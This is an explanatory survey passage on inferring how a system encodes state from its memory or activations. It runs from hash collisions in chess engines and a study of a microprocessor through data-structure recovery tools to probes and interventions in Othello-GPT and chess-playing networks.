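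With short enough keys, the errors begin to show. In a forum post from 2001, before the study, Hyatt reported "horrible results" from long searches on a Cray supercomputer with 32-bit keys. Scores and best moves changed, and in endgames the program detected hundreds of thousands of impossible stored moves per minute. Schröder's first hash table, which also used 32-bit keys, worked well in the middle of the game but "went terribly wrong" in late endgames.

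These reports are compatible with the later study, because a short key can produce an error rate far above Hyatt and Cozzie's lower rates. If a program uses 20 of the 32 bits to choose an entry, only 12 remain to distinguish the positions that share it. In a full table, one in 4,096 lookups that should find nothing finds a false match, and a larger table raises the rate.

### When an error reaches the board

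Even rare collisions can matter in the wrong place. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, reports in *Bug in Multiple Chess Programs* (2007) that a collision caused the engine Shredder to blunder a bishop and lose a tournament game in 2005. He reproduced the blunder, but only with a very small, two-megabyte table.

In his analysis of a 2006 world championship game between Veselin Topalov and Vladimir Kramnik, Regan also found a position where the engine Toga II went wrong more reliably. The position is a draw, but it contains long sequences of checks that leave Black almost no choice. Black therefore has no other move to avoid a false score in White's favour, and the score can pass all the way up the search. Toga wrongly scored the position as a win for White with a 64-megabyte table but not with a 32-megabyte one. When Regan restarted the count for the 50-move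 rule, which slightly changed the engine's scores, the error occurred with the 32-megabyte table instead.

Rotating or reflecting the board also changed the result. The position has no pawns or castling rights, so neither change affects who is winning, but both put the pieces on different squares and so give the position a different hash key. Regan concluded that collisions in the hash table caused the different results.

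The evidence points to the table but doesn't show what went wrong there. A full table has to discard old entries, and its size and keys determine which ones. Muller pointed out in the thread with Schröder's results that an engine that discards different entries searches a slightly different tree, and that alone can change its choice of move. Toga might have used a score from the wrong position or lost a correct score that it needed. Either would make its evaluation depend on the size of its memory, so the two would look the same from outside. Regan wrote that a full investigation would require changing the source code, for example to also store the whole board in each entry and report any mismatch.

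## Reading a machine's memory without knowing its encoding

Regan knew what Toga's hash table was for and what its entries meant, so he could say which changes to the source code would expose the fault. An investigator examining an unfamiliar machine may be able to record every memory cell and still not know the abstraction function, the rule for reading those cells as a state of the task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how much the standard methods of brain research reveal in that situation. They applied the methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely, so they could check the answers.

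### A processor studied like a brain

The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. The Visual6502 project had removed the casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. A simulation based on that wiring gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at each moment.

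Jonas and Kording ran the Atari games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* on the simulated chip. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and nobody had reconstructed the hardware for the controls. The "behaviour" they studied was each game starting up.

Brain researchers often infer what a region does from what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on and checking whether the game still drew its first frame.

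| Games that failed to start | Transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| one | 186 |
| two | 200 |
| all three | 1,560 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so there is presumably a small slip somewhere.)

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, which different programs use at different times. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding of "Donkey Kong transistors" among them "grossly misleading". Suppose *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that subtracts before it draws its first frame. Damage to a transistor needed for subtraction would then stop only *Donkey Kong*, even though the transistor does nothing specific to that game and *Space Invaders* might need it a second later.

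The chip also reads its instructions from external memory, and all three games run on the same transistors. The differences between *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* are therefore in their programs, which this experiment did not change.

The other methods found real patterns too, but these were hard to interpret:

- **Response to brightness.** Some neurons in the visual system respond most to a particular brightness. A few transistors also seemed to, when Jonas and Kording compared how often they switched on with the brightness of the latest pixel. None of the five examples in the paper has a direct role in setting the brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game.
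- **Influence between regions.** A statistical method tested whether past activity in one part of the chip helped to predict activity in another. It correctly linked the circuits that decode instructions to the processor's status bits. In *Pitfall*, it missed the influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, on the other registers.
- **Shared patterns of activity.** Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. One closely followed the chip's clock, and another the signal for reading or writing memory. Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the components with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Someone who had never heard of a clock signal would have had six wavy lines.

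Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain differs from a processor, but argue that many of the differences should make the chip easier to study. The chip has one type of transistor where the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, it has no randomness, and experimenters can record or change any part of it. But a processor is built to run any program, whereas much of a brain's wiring is presumably specific to what the brain does, so damage to a brain region could be more informative than damage to a transistor. They also accept that studying the responses of single units may be better justified in brains, whose regions seem more specialised, but warn that this specialisation may be partly an illusion.

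They also describe their use of the methods as naïve, and they studied the chip only while three games started up, which is a narrow range of behaviour. They suggest that researchers would learn more from damaging transistors if the chip repeated a single arithmetic operation. A better theory would have helped most, because if they hadn't known about adders, they would have had no reason to look for one.

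### A hash table nobody has heard of

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, devised a thought experiment about an investigator who has no such theory. The investigator, Green, can see the contents of a computer's memory but can't use its screen or keyboard or read the program's code. The program uses a hash table, which puts each item in a slot computed from its key. Benson-Tilsen asks how Green, who has never come across a hash table or anything similar, could get the idea of one.

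Benson-Tilsen thinks that studying the memory is a poor way to get it. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The slot an item occupies depends on things that don't matter to the task, such as the order in which the items arrived, where in memory the table begins and, in some programming languages, a random seed that changes with each run.
2. The same data can therefore produce a different pattern each time.
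3. Green looks for patterns, makes guesses that would explain them, and keeps a guess only if it soon leads to better predictions of the memory's contents.
4. Someone who is halfway to the idea of a hash table may predict no better than someone who has no idea at all, so Green drops the useful guesses along with the useless ones.
5. Green is therefore unlikely to arrive at the idea efficiently, even though the data would support it once Green had it.

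The 11-slot table that held the keys 20, 21 and 31 is enough to show the problem. Its slots are remainders after division by 11, so the keys move if the multiplier changes from 7 to another number:

```
slot             0   1   2   3   4   5   6   7   8   9   10
multiply by 7    .   .   .   .   21  .   .   .   20  31  .
multiply by 3    .   .   .   .   .   20  31  .   21  .   .
multiply by 5    .   20  31  .   .   .   21  .   .   .   .
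```

The program always assigns 20 and 31 the same slot, because they differ by 11, and 31, which arrived second, goes in the next one. Green might notice that 31 always comes straight after 20 and wrongly conclude that the program keeps them together on purpose.

Benson-Tilsen advises Green to stop staring at the memory and try to make a computer do something useful. For example, someone running a slow calculation on a long list with many repeats needs a quick way to check whether an item has come up before. That person might well invent a hash table, and could then recognise one in another machine's memory. Benson-Tilsen thinks the same applies to minds, and that brain recordings are a poor source of the concepts needed to understand them. He accepts that studying the data would work eventually.

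He also distinguishes prediction from understanding. An automatic search might find a program that correctly predicts the next state of the memory and still leave Green with no idea what a hash table is. Someone who understood hash tables could build one from scratch, adapt it to another purpose or explain it in a few paragraphs.

A reader objected that the example is unusually difficult because hash functions are designed to be extremely hard to reverse. Cryptographic ones are, but an ordinary hash table doesn't need such a function, and Crosby and Wallach easily found thousands of strings that collided in Perl. Benson-Tilsen replied that an expert could still recognise a hash table from its collisions and from the way it moves to a larger space when it fills up. In any case, he said, another unfamiliar data structure would work just as well.

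The same reader suggested giving the machine simple sums and looking for the activity that goes with them. Benson-Tilsen thought this could be useful but wouldn't lead quickly to the central ideas. Still, he had ruled out normal use of the machine only for the sake of the argument, and said that anyone who could use it normally should.

Step 4 is the most doubtful. In *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures*, Dmitry Vaintrob, who writes about physics and neural networks, says he agrees with only about half of Benson-Tilsen's argument. His counterexample is physics, which was as foreign to people's earlier ideas as any alien computer. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists used rules for electron orbits that roughly fitted the measurements, although everyone admitted that the rules didn't make sense. Werner Heisenberg then found a better theory by arranging numbers from this half-right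 one in a matrix.

Commenters replied that physics is unusually easy because data are almost unlimited, theories are easy to test, and parts that scientists understand separately combine in predictable ways. Physicists can also run experiments, while Green can only observe. Electrons follow the same laws in every laboratory, but changing a hash table's seed changes where it stores its keys. Vaintrob's example is a good answer to step 4 but does not address the first two steps.

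### Finding structures in a snapshot

An investigator who already has suitable ideas can learn a fair amount from memory alone. In 2008 Anthony Cozzie, who had studied hash collisions in chess with Hyatt, helped to build a program called Laika that looks for data structures in a snapshot of another program's memory. Cozzie, Stratton and colleagues, in *Digging For Data Structures*, relied on the fact that most programs contain many copies of a few types of object. A program might have thousands of customer records, for instance, all with the same fields in the same order. Some objects also contain pointers, which are the addresses of other objects. Laika uses these facts as follows:

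1. It labels each machine word as an address, a zero, text or other data. A word counts as an address if its value falls within the memory that the program uses for its objects.
2. It assumes that an object begins wherever a pointer leads, and that the object ends before the next one begins.
3. It groups objects whose labels come in a similar order. Two objects that both read "address, address, text" may well be of the same type.
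4. It gives each possible grouping a score and searches for the best.

The score comes from Bayes's rule:

score = P(memory | types, objects) × P(objects | types) × P(types)

The first factor measures how well the proposed types fit the labels. The second is 0 if two objects overlap and 1 otherwise. The third is lower when there are more types, which stops Laika from creating a new type for every object.

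The memory of the programs that Cozzie and colleagues tested was messy. Objects in use filled only about 45% of the space set aside for them, and only 30% of the objects contained a pointer.

Cozzie and colleagues measured both how often objects that Laika grouped together were of the same type and how often it grouped together objects of the same type. They needed both measures because Laika could get a perfect score on the first by putting every object in its own group, and on the second by putting all the objects in one group. Across seven programs, the scores were 68% and 65%. They rose to 80% and 70% when the researchers supplied the size and location of each object. Results were much better for a small program with 215 objects (87% and 100%) than for one with almost 21,000 (52% and 49%).

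Some of Laika's errors are informative. Each object in a binary tree has room for two pointers to objects below it, and both pointers are zero in the objects at the bottom. Laika may therefore sort the objects in a large tree into two types, although the programmer defined only one.

Laika also recovers much less than an abstraction function. Suppose a chess program stores one byte per square, with 0 for an empty square, on a machine with eight-byte words. Each rank fills one word, so Laika would label the starting position like this:

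```
data  data  zero  zero  zero  zero  data  data
```

It would not distinguish a rook from a pawn. The labels would change as soon as a pawn advanced to the third rank.

Even so, the groups can show that two programs are related. Cozzie and colleagues had Laika analyse the memory of two programs together and counted how often objects from both ended up in the same group. This method detected three families of malicious software with no errors on the few samples they had kept for testing (17 for one family, with 14 ordinary programs). Their accuracy estimates of more than 99% come from a statistical model, not from a larger test.

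They pointed out that a malicious program could hide its data structures from Laika by XORing every byte with a constant. The program would have to undo the XOR whenever it used the data, as in Anderson's recipe for imitation. No information would be lost, but the stored addresses would no longer look like addresses.

### Running the code to test a guess

People who analyse software for security flaws often have a program's machine instructions but not its source code. The source code usually gives the type of each value, such as a whole number, a piece of text or a record with several fields. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, discard most of this type information. *From Heuristics to Transformers* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tools that try to recover it. The basic principle is to infer a value's type from how the instructions use it. For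 example, a value used as an address is probably a pointer.

The instructions don't always show how a program organizes its data. In one of the survey's examples, the source code defines a point with two whole-number coordinates, *x* and *y*, and sets *y* to 4. The compiled instruction writes 4 to a place four bytes past a given address, and it would look the same if the program were setting the second item of an array. Hex-Rays, a well-known tool for turning machine code back into something like source code, treated the two coordinates as unrelated variables.

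Many recovery tools rely on another program to locate the variables before they work out the types. *Beyond the Edge of Function* (2025) explains that its own tool, ByteTR, and several similar ones work this way.

Running the program gives further evidence. *Toward Automatic Data Structure Replacement for Effective Parallelization* (Jung and Clark, 2009) describes a tool that identifies a program's data structures by adding monitoring instructions to the program and observing it as it runs. In *LOHRE* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a layout for a data structure and then designs inputs to test it.

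One of their examples happens to be a function that searches a hash table. The table has an eight-byte field that might be a pointer or just a large number. LOHRE prepares two inputs that differ only in this field, and runs the function on both:

- If the field contains the address of a suitable record, the function reads the record, finds the item and finishes normally.
- If the field contains an ordinary number, the function tries to use it as an address and stops with a memory error.

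The field must therefore be a pointer. LOHRE also compares how much of the code each run reaches, because an input with the wrong layout often fails an early check.

Jiang and colleagues tested the system on RealType, a collection of programs whose data structures are known, and on components of Windows. They counted a structure as correct only if its size and the position and type of every field were right:

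| System | RealType | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| LOHRE | 57.85% | 35.6% |
| LOHRE without test runs | 19.28% | 9.2% |
| ReSym | 23.40% | 13.3% |
| Idioms | 13.85% | 2.2% |

ReSym and Idioms use language models but don't run the code. The models differ between systems, so the fairest comparison is between LOHRE with and without its test runs. The test runs roughly tripled its accuracy on RealType. LOHRE also combines evidence from different functions, since one function may use only part of a structure. Without this combined evidence, its accuracy on Windows fell to 10.0%.

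Given the same hash-table function, Idioms described the table as a tree. Its model was trained on source code that presumably included many hash tables, so unlike Green it had the concept, but it had no way to check whether its guess was wrong.

LOHRE's accuracy on RealType fell to 16.7% when the field names in a structure also had to match the programmer's. The compiled programs didn't contain those names, so the model had to guess them from how the code used each field.

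### Looking for a chessboard

An investigator who knows chess can search for the board in an unfamiliar chess program's memory without knowing its codes for the pieces. At the start of a game, White's back rank is rook, knight, bishop, queen, king, bishop, knight, rook. The investigator can therefore look for eight evenly spaced cells in which the first matches the eighth, the second the seventh and the third the sixth, while the middle two differ. This search would find most boards that have one cell per square. It would miss bitboards, which need a different search, and hash keys, which have no such pattern.

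If the investigator can also make moves, they can compare the memory before and after. Here is what changes when White moves a pawn from a2 to a3:

| Encoding | Change in memory |
|---|---|
| 64 cells, numbered along the ranks | the pawn's code moves from cell 8 to cell 16 |
| 10 × 12 board | the pawn's code moves from cell 31 to cell 41 |
| 0x88 board | the pawn's code moves from cell 16 to cell 32 |
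| bitboards | a 1 moves from bit 8 to bit 16 in two words, one for pawns and one for White |
| hash key | about half of the 64 bits change |

The distance between the two changed cells gives the length of a row (8, 10 or 16), even if the investigator doesn't know where the array begins. Other parts of memory will change too, such as the side to move and the results of the program's search, so the investigator would need several moves to pick out the board.

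A program with a row length of 16 might use the 0x88 test or a wide border of sentinels. If the spare cells contain different values, they probably aren't sentinels. If they all contain the same value, they might be sentinels or unused cells that the program once cleared. To tell which, the investigator would have to read the instructions and see whether the program ANDs each destination with 0x88 or checks what is stored there.

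## How game-playing networks encode the board

Nobody assigned a neural network's activations to squares, so none of these searches would find a board inside one. Researchers instead train a second, much smaller program to read the position from the activations. Board games suit this work because anyone with a list of the moves can check the program's answer.

### A network trained on lists of moves

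In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue unfinished games of Othello. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and takes a sequence of moves as input. For each move, it computes 512 activations in each of eight layers. In every layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier moves, and ordinary units then process the result. The last layer scores each of the 60 squares where a player can place a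 disc.

The network receives each move as a number from 1 to 60 and is never given the board itself. The squares are numbered along the rows, which are lettered here, skipping the four centre squares, so A4 is 4 and H6 is 58. Because of the gap, moving down a row doesn't always add the same amount, as it would if every square were numbered, as on a chessboard. Moving from C3 to D3 adds 8, but moving from C6 to D6 adds 6. In any case, the network uses the numbers only as arbitrary names.

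Li and colleagues trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it learned to play legally but not well. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was only 0.02%.

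### Reading the board with a probe

A probe is a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. Li and colleagues used probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Their simplest probe was linear. For each square, it multiplied each of the 512 activations by its own weight and added the results to get a total for "black". It did the same with other weights for "white" and "empty", then picked the label with the largest total. Their non-linear probe was a small neural network with a layer of extra units between the activations and the totals.

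They trained separate probes for each layer. These are the error rates at the layer where each probe did best:

| Network | Linear probe | Non-linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |
| trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |

The untrained network is a check on the probes. Its activations still depend on the moves, so a probe can recover something about the board from those activations. A powerful enough probe could even recover the list of moves and replay the game, as the abstraction function for a chess database does. The probe, rather than the network, would then be computing the board. The non-linear probe was probably not doing this, since it did little better than the linear one on the untrained network.

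Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. The information might be a by-product of some other calculation and have no effect on the output, just as a solver for Amarel's river puzzle could store the missionaries' names without using them.

### Changing the position from inside

To find out whether Othello-GPT used the board, Li and colleagues carried out interventions, which are deliberate changes to a network's internal state made to see how the output changes. An intervention went like this:

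1. They gave the network an unfinished game and picked one square, for example one with a white disc.
2. Partway through the calculation, they adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe reported a black disc there.
3. They let the next layer run. It tended to restore the original disc, so they made the adjustment again, and repeated this up to the last layer.
4. They compared the network's highest-scoring moves with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

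If the altered board had eight legal moves, the researchers took the network's top eight and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out, so every wrong choice counted twice. Over 1,000 positions the average was 0.12 errors, or about six wrong choices per 100 positions, compared with 2.68 errors without the intervention. On another 1,000 altered boards, which no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The network can't have memorised the right moves for those boards, so this is good evidence that its choice of moves depends on the information the probe reads.

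In Hoare's terms, a probe estimates all or part of the abstraction function. The intervention tests whether the network's answers are right for the position this function returns.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

The failure of the linear probes suggested that Othello-GPT encoded the board in a complicated way. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda doubted this. A network works mainly with weighted sums, so he expected it to store facts in a form that it could extract with such sums. He also thought that methods as powerful as the small-step adjustment could easily give misleading results.

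In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he worked out the network's encoding of the board from a single unit. When Black was to move, the unit responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 (he numbers the rows from 0). When White was to move, it responded to those squares with the colors reversed. In both cases, the disc on D1 belonged to the opponent and the disc on E2 to the player about to move.

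Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea by training linear probes with new labels. A disc was now "mine" if it had the colour of the player about to move, and "theirs" otherwise. At the best layer for each probe, they got these results:

| Probe | Labels | Squares correct |
|---|---|---|
| linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
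| non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| linear | mine, theirs, empty | 99.6% |

The new labels also simplified the interventions. A linear probe's 512 weights for "mine" on a given square can be treated as a direction, and adding a multiple of them to the activations raises the probe's total for that label. One addition per layer could therefore replace the older method's repeated small steps. Flipping a disc this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method and 2.72 with no intervention. Erasing a disc gave 0.02, compared with 0.11 and 2.73.

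With these labels, a disc that isn't flipped changes its label on every turn. Suppose Black opens with C5, which traps the white disc on D5. The disc on E5 stays black, but its label changes from "mine" when Black is to play to "theirs" when White is to play. A program that stored these labels in one cell per square would have to rewrite the cell of every unflipped disc after each move. A transformer has nothing to rewrite because it computes a fresh set of activations for every move in the list. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that drew on every other move, and so on the moves of one player.

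The labels "mine" and "theirs" also suit the rules of Othello. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that finding the legal moves requires knowing only which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. A network that uses these labels can apply the same procedure to both sides. Samuel's saved checkers positions and Stockfish's feature lists also take a player's point of view, but people designed those representations.

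### Why black and white defeated the linear probe

A disc's colour follows from two facts: whose turn it is, and whether the disc is "mine" or "theirs". There are four cases:

| To move | *t* | Disc | *r* | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | mine | 0 | black |
| Black | 0 | theirs | 1 | white |
| White | 1 | mine | 0 | white |
| White | 1 | theirs | 1 | black |

The disc is white when exactly one of *t* and *r* is 1, so its colour is their exclusive-or, the operation chess programs use for hash keys. Nanda speculated that Li and colleagues' non-linear probe had extracted *t* and *r* from the activations and computed their exclusive-or.

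A linear probe can't do this. Suppose it can read *t* and *r* from the activations. It can only multiply each by a weight and add a constant:

total = *a* × *t* + *b* × *r* + *c*

Say that a positive total means white and a negative one means black. The four rows of the table then require

- *c* < 0
- *b* + *c* > 0
- *a* + *c* > 0
- *a* + *b* + *c* < 0

Adding the two middle lines gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* > 0, but adding the first and last gives *a* + *b* + 2*c* < 0. These can't both be true, so no choice of weights works.

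A non-linear probe needs only two extra units. One computes *t* + *r*, and the other computes *t* + *r* − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero. Subtracting twice the second from the first gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four rows.

The argument holds only if the activations contain no other linear trace of the colour. The linear probe's poor score is evidence that there is none, because the probe could have used a separate direction for black and white if Othello-GPT had stored one. A non-linear probe can recover the colour, so the activations do contain it, but it is less explicit in Kirsh's sense than "mine" and "theirs".

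The linear probe's 75% accuracy is what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colours on the others. Averaged over a game, about half the squares are empty, so the probe would get that half right, plus half of the rest. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, but the usual training method penalises confident mistakes. If the four cases are equally common, the best a linear rule can do under that method is give both colours even odds.

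Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a general way to judge such scores. It compares a probe's score with a floor, which is the score that simple facts about the input already allow, and a ceiling, which is the best score that the whole input allows:

share recovered = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score at or below the floor doesn't show that the network has computed anything beyond those simple facts. For Othello, these could be which squares players have already used. The floor would then be about 75% or higher by the calculation above, so the linear probe's score with black and white doesn't show that the network tracks colours.

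### A board or a collection of local rules

According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), earlier research suggested that the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

The second step may be a collection of local rules. When Nanda looked again at his alternating unit, it seemed to respond when C0 was empty, D1 was "theirs" and E2 was "mine". These squares lie on a diagonal, so this is the condition for trapping a disc on D1 by playing on C0. Every legal move in Othello depends on a similar pattern of an empty square, a run of enemy discs and then one of the player's own. There are 960 such patterns, counting every square, direction and length of run. A network with a unit for each could find every legal move without a general representation of a line.

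Local rules can also determine part of the board. A square outside the centre is empty exactly when its name hasn't appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer's attention heads, and with 98.9% accuracy immediately after them.

Late in the game, the two steps don't always occur in order. Nanda and colleagues looked for the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest at which the network's top choices were exactly the legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full board. This was still true when the probes had to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the discs that made the moves legal.

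The researchers suggested that Othello-GPT has simpler rules for crowded boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. But interventions on its internal representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without them, so it was still using that representation. The network therefore seems to have more than one way of finding a legal move.

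*MetaOthello* (2026) adds evidence from other networks that learned variants of the game. Some variants had different rules, and one kept the usual rules but scrambled the names of the moves. Linear probes recovered whether each square was "mine", "theirs" or "empty" in every variant, although less accurately when one network had learned several. This encoding of the board is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Scrambling the names wouldn't matter to a network that learned only that variant, because the original names were arbitrary too.

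### Whether the encoded board has a shape

Othello-GPT's encoding reflects the layout of its board, unlike a row of 64 memory cells, where nothing shows that cells 7 and 8 are on opposite sides of a chessboard. Li and colleagues treated their probe's weights for each square as a point in space, reduced the points to a few dimensions so they could plot them, and drew lines between neighbouring squares. The result looked roughly like a grid. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly pictures the network's internal board as two sorts of seeds arranged in a grid that shows the state of an Othello game.

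The grid in Li and colleagues' plot is weaker evidence than it looks. An untrained network produced a jumbled version of the grid, and they thought the pattern might reflect correlations between neighbouring squares. Moves tend to turn over several discs in a row, so neighbours often share a colour, which could give them similar weights even if the network never uses the similarity.

Squares and colours may combine in a simpler, more regular way. A set of linear probes has 64 × 3 = 192 separate directions, and nothing in the method connects "mine on D5" with "mine on D6". *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats the square and the colour as separate concepts and finds structure that the directions share. In a tensor product, one list of numbers stands for the square and another for the colour, and multiplying every number in one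 by every number in the other gives the code for the pair. Such an encoding would be closer to the formulas programmers write, in which one rule covers the whole board.

### Chess-GPT

Li and colleagues had much less success with championship games, perhaps because they had only about 140,000 of them. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, turned to chess, where far more games are available. His *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* describes a network with 50 million weights, trained on 5 million games in which Stockfish played White against versions of itself of varying strength. The network learned to predict the next character in a text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". This text omits the knight's starting square, so a reader needs to know the position to tell which square is now empty.

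The network made legal moves 99.7% of the time. A linear probe chose among 13 labels for each square (empty, or one of six pieces on either side) and was right for 99.2% of squares. A linear probe on an untrained network of the same size was right for 70.6%.

As with Othello, the probe's accuracy depended on how the pieces were labelled. A single linear probe for white and black pieces, trained on all moves, got only 86% of squares right. This is higher than the 75% in Othello, presumably because White's pieces are usually on White's side of the board, so the square is a clue to the colour.

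An accuracy of 99.2% per square can still leave mistakes in many positions. With 64 squares, an error rate of 0.8% means an average of 0.51 wrong squares per position. If no position had more than one error, 51% of positions would contain a mistake. If errors occurred independently, 40% would, since 0.992^64 is about 0.60. If errors tended to occur together in the same positions, the share would be lower still.

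The many squares that are empty or still hold their starting piece are also easy to get right, but they do not explain the high score. When *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) left out empty squares and the starting arrangement, the score of a linear probe on a chess network, which penalizes both missed pieces and false alarms, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) sets a stricter task by requiring a network to predict the complete state of the game after every move, including facts such as castling rights that a probe for the 64 squares does not cover.

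*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) added interventions to Karvonen's earlier experiments, using networks trained on 16 million games from Lichess. Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the text of the game unchanged. If the network then moved as though the pawn were gone, its moves would be legal on a board without it. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on that board, compared with 40.5% when Karvonen left the activations alone. The subtraction also made the probe's readings for the other pawns less distinct.

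The same networks also encoded the players' skill, which isn't part of a chess position. A linear probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, against 69.3% for an untrained network. Encoding skill makes sense because weak and strong players choose different moves. Karvonen also took the average activations in games by strong players, subtracted the average for weak ones, and added the difference to the network's activations as it played. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. From the normal starting position, it rose only from 69.6% to 72.3%. The random moves had probably led the network to continue in the style of weak players.

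These experiments don't explain how a network computes the board from the moves. In 2025 Aaron Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposed an algorithm for a network of this type. Any such explanation has to account for Karvonen's finding that an eight-layer network represented the board accurately by its sixth layer, while a 16-layer network didn't reach comparable accuracy until its twelfth. If networks computed the board as early as possible, the deeper one should have finished by about the same layer as the other.

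### The limits of editing a chess network

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, removed pieces in the same way from a 12-layer network trained on 94 million games. After the edit, about 88% of the network's total probability went to moves that were legal without the piece, up from 41%.

In one example, Davis and colleagues changed two pawns at once. After White moved a pawn to e4 and Black replied with a pawn to d5, the network gave a probability of 75.8% to capturing the d5 pawn. The researchers then added the directions for black pawns on d7 and e5 and subtracted those for black pawns on d5 and e7, which corresponds to the position if Black had played e5 instead. White's e4 pawn has no legal move in that position, and the network gave moving it almost no probability. The most probable move, at 76%,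 was with the pawn on d2.

A random edit of the same size left the network's preferred move unchanged 98.75% of the time, so the effect of an edit depends on its direction, not just its size.

Edits based on sparse autoencoders were far less successful. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers hope each number will represent a single concept. Davis and colleagues expanded 768 activations to 12,288 numbers this way, but the resulting edits did barely better than no edit. They think this is because training rewards an autoencoder for reproducing the activations, not for separating pieces from squares.

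Probes read the board best at layers 7 and 8, with about 95% of squares correct, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7. Similarly, in Karvonen's eight-layer network, the probe did best at layer 6, while edits to a single layer succeeded most often at layer 5 (85.5%) and much less often at layer 1 (7.7%) or layer 8 (42.5%). Davis and colleagues explain that edits work less well when they come before the network has computed the board or after it has used the board to choose a move. A probe may therefore succeed by reading a leftover copy of the board that the network no longer uses.

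They also tested whether the encoding depends on the route to a position by comparing the activations for different sequences of moves that led to the same arrangement of pieces. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Compared with unrelated positions, the similarity was 0.04 higher at the input and 0.70 higher after the last layer. Their conclusion that the network represents the position independently of its history is a little too strong, because the activations are only similar, not identical like hash keys for the same position, and the remaining differences could encode the earlier moves. Some similarity near the output is also expected, because the same arrangement usually allows the same moves.

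Davis and colleagues labelled pieces as white or black, but they trained a separate probe for each stage of a move, such as choosing the square that White moves from. When it is always White's turn, "white" and "mine" are the same label, so their probes would work with either encoding, and their results don't contradict the earlier ones.

### Networks with a place for each square

In Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT, each list of activations corresponds to a point in the record of the game and mixes together information about all 64 squares. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on a large neural network, instead receives the position itself. Its transformer processes the squares as a language model processes words, with a separate list of activations for each square in every layer.

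An experimenter can therefore change the activations for one square and leave the rest alone, without first training a probe to find them. This helped Jenner and colleagues, whose 2024 work *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) summarises, to show that Leela's network looks ahead. Three results pointed that way:

- In some positions, the activations for squares involved in later moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the next move.
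- Some attention heads carried information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier ones.
- A simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, in positions where Leela saw a single best line of play.

The same experiments would have been much harder with Chess-GPT, because its activations have no separate part for the square where a piece might land two turns later.

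The design gives each square a place in the network but doesn't determine what the network stores there. Attention heads move information between squares, so the activations for d5 can describe a threat from h1 or a possible future move. Someone who interpreted them only as a record of what is on d5 would miss that the network is looking ahead.

Tying activations to squares doesn't seem to reduce playing strength. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a design of this kind that added more than 100 Elo points to Leela and helped it beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. The improvement came from the whole design, which also changed how the network represents positions on the board and produces its moves.

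### Human concepts in chess networks

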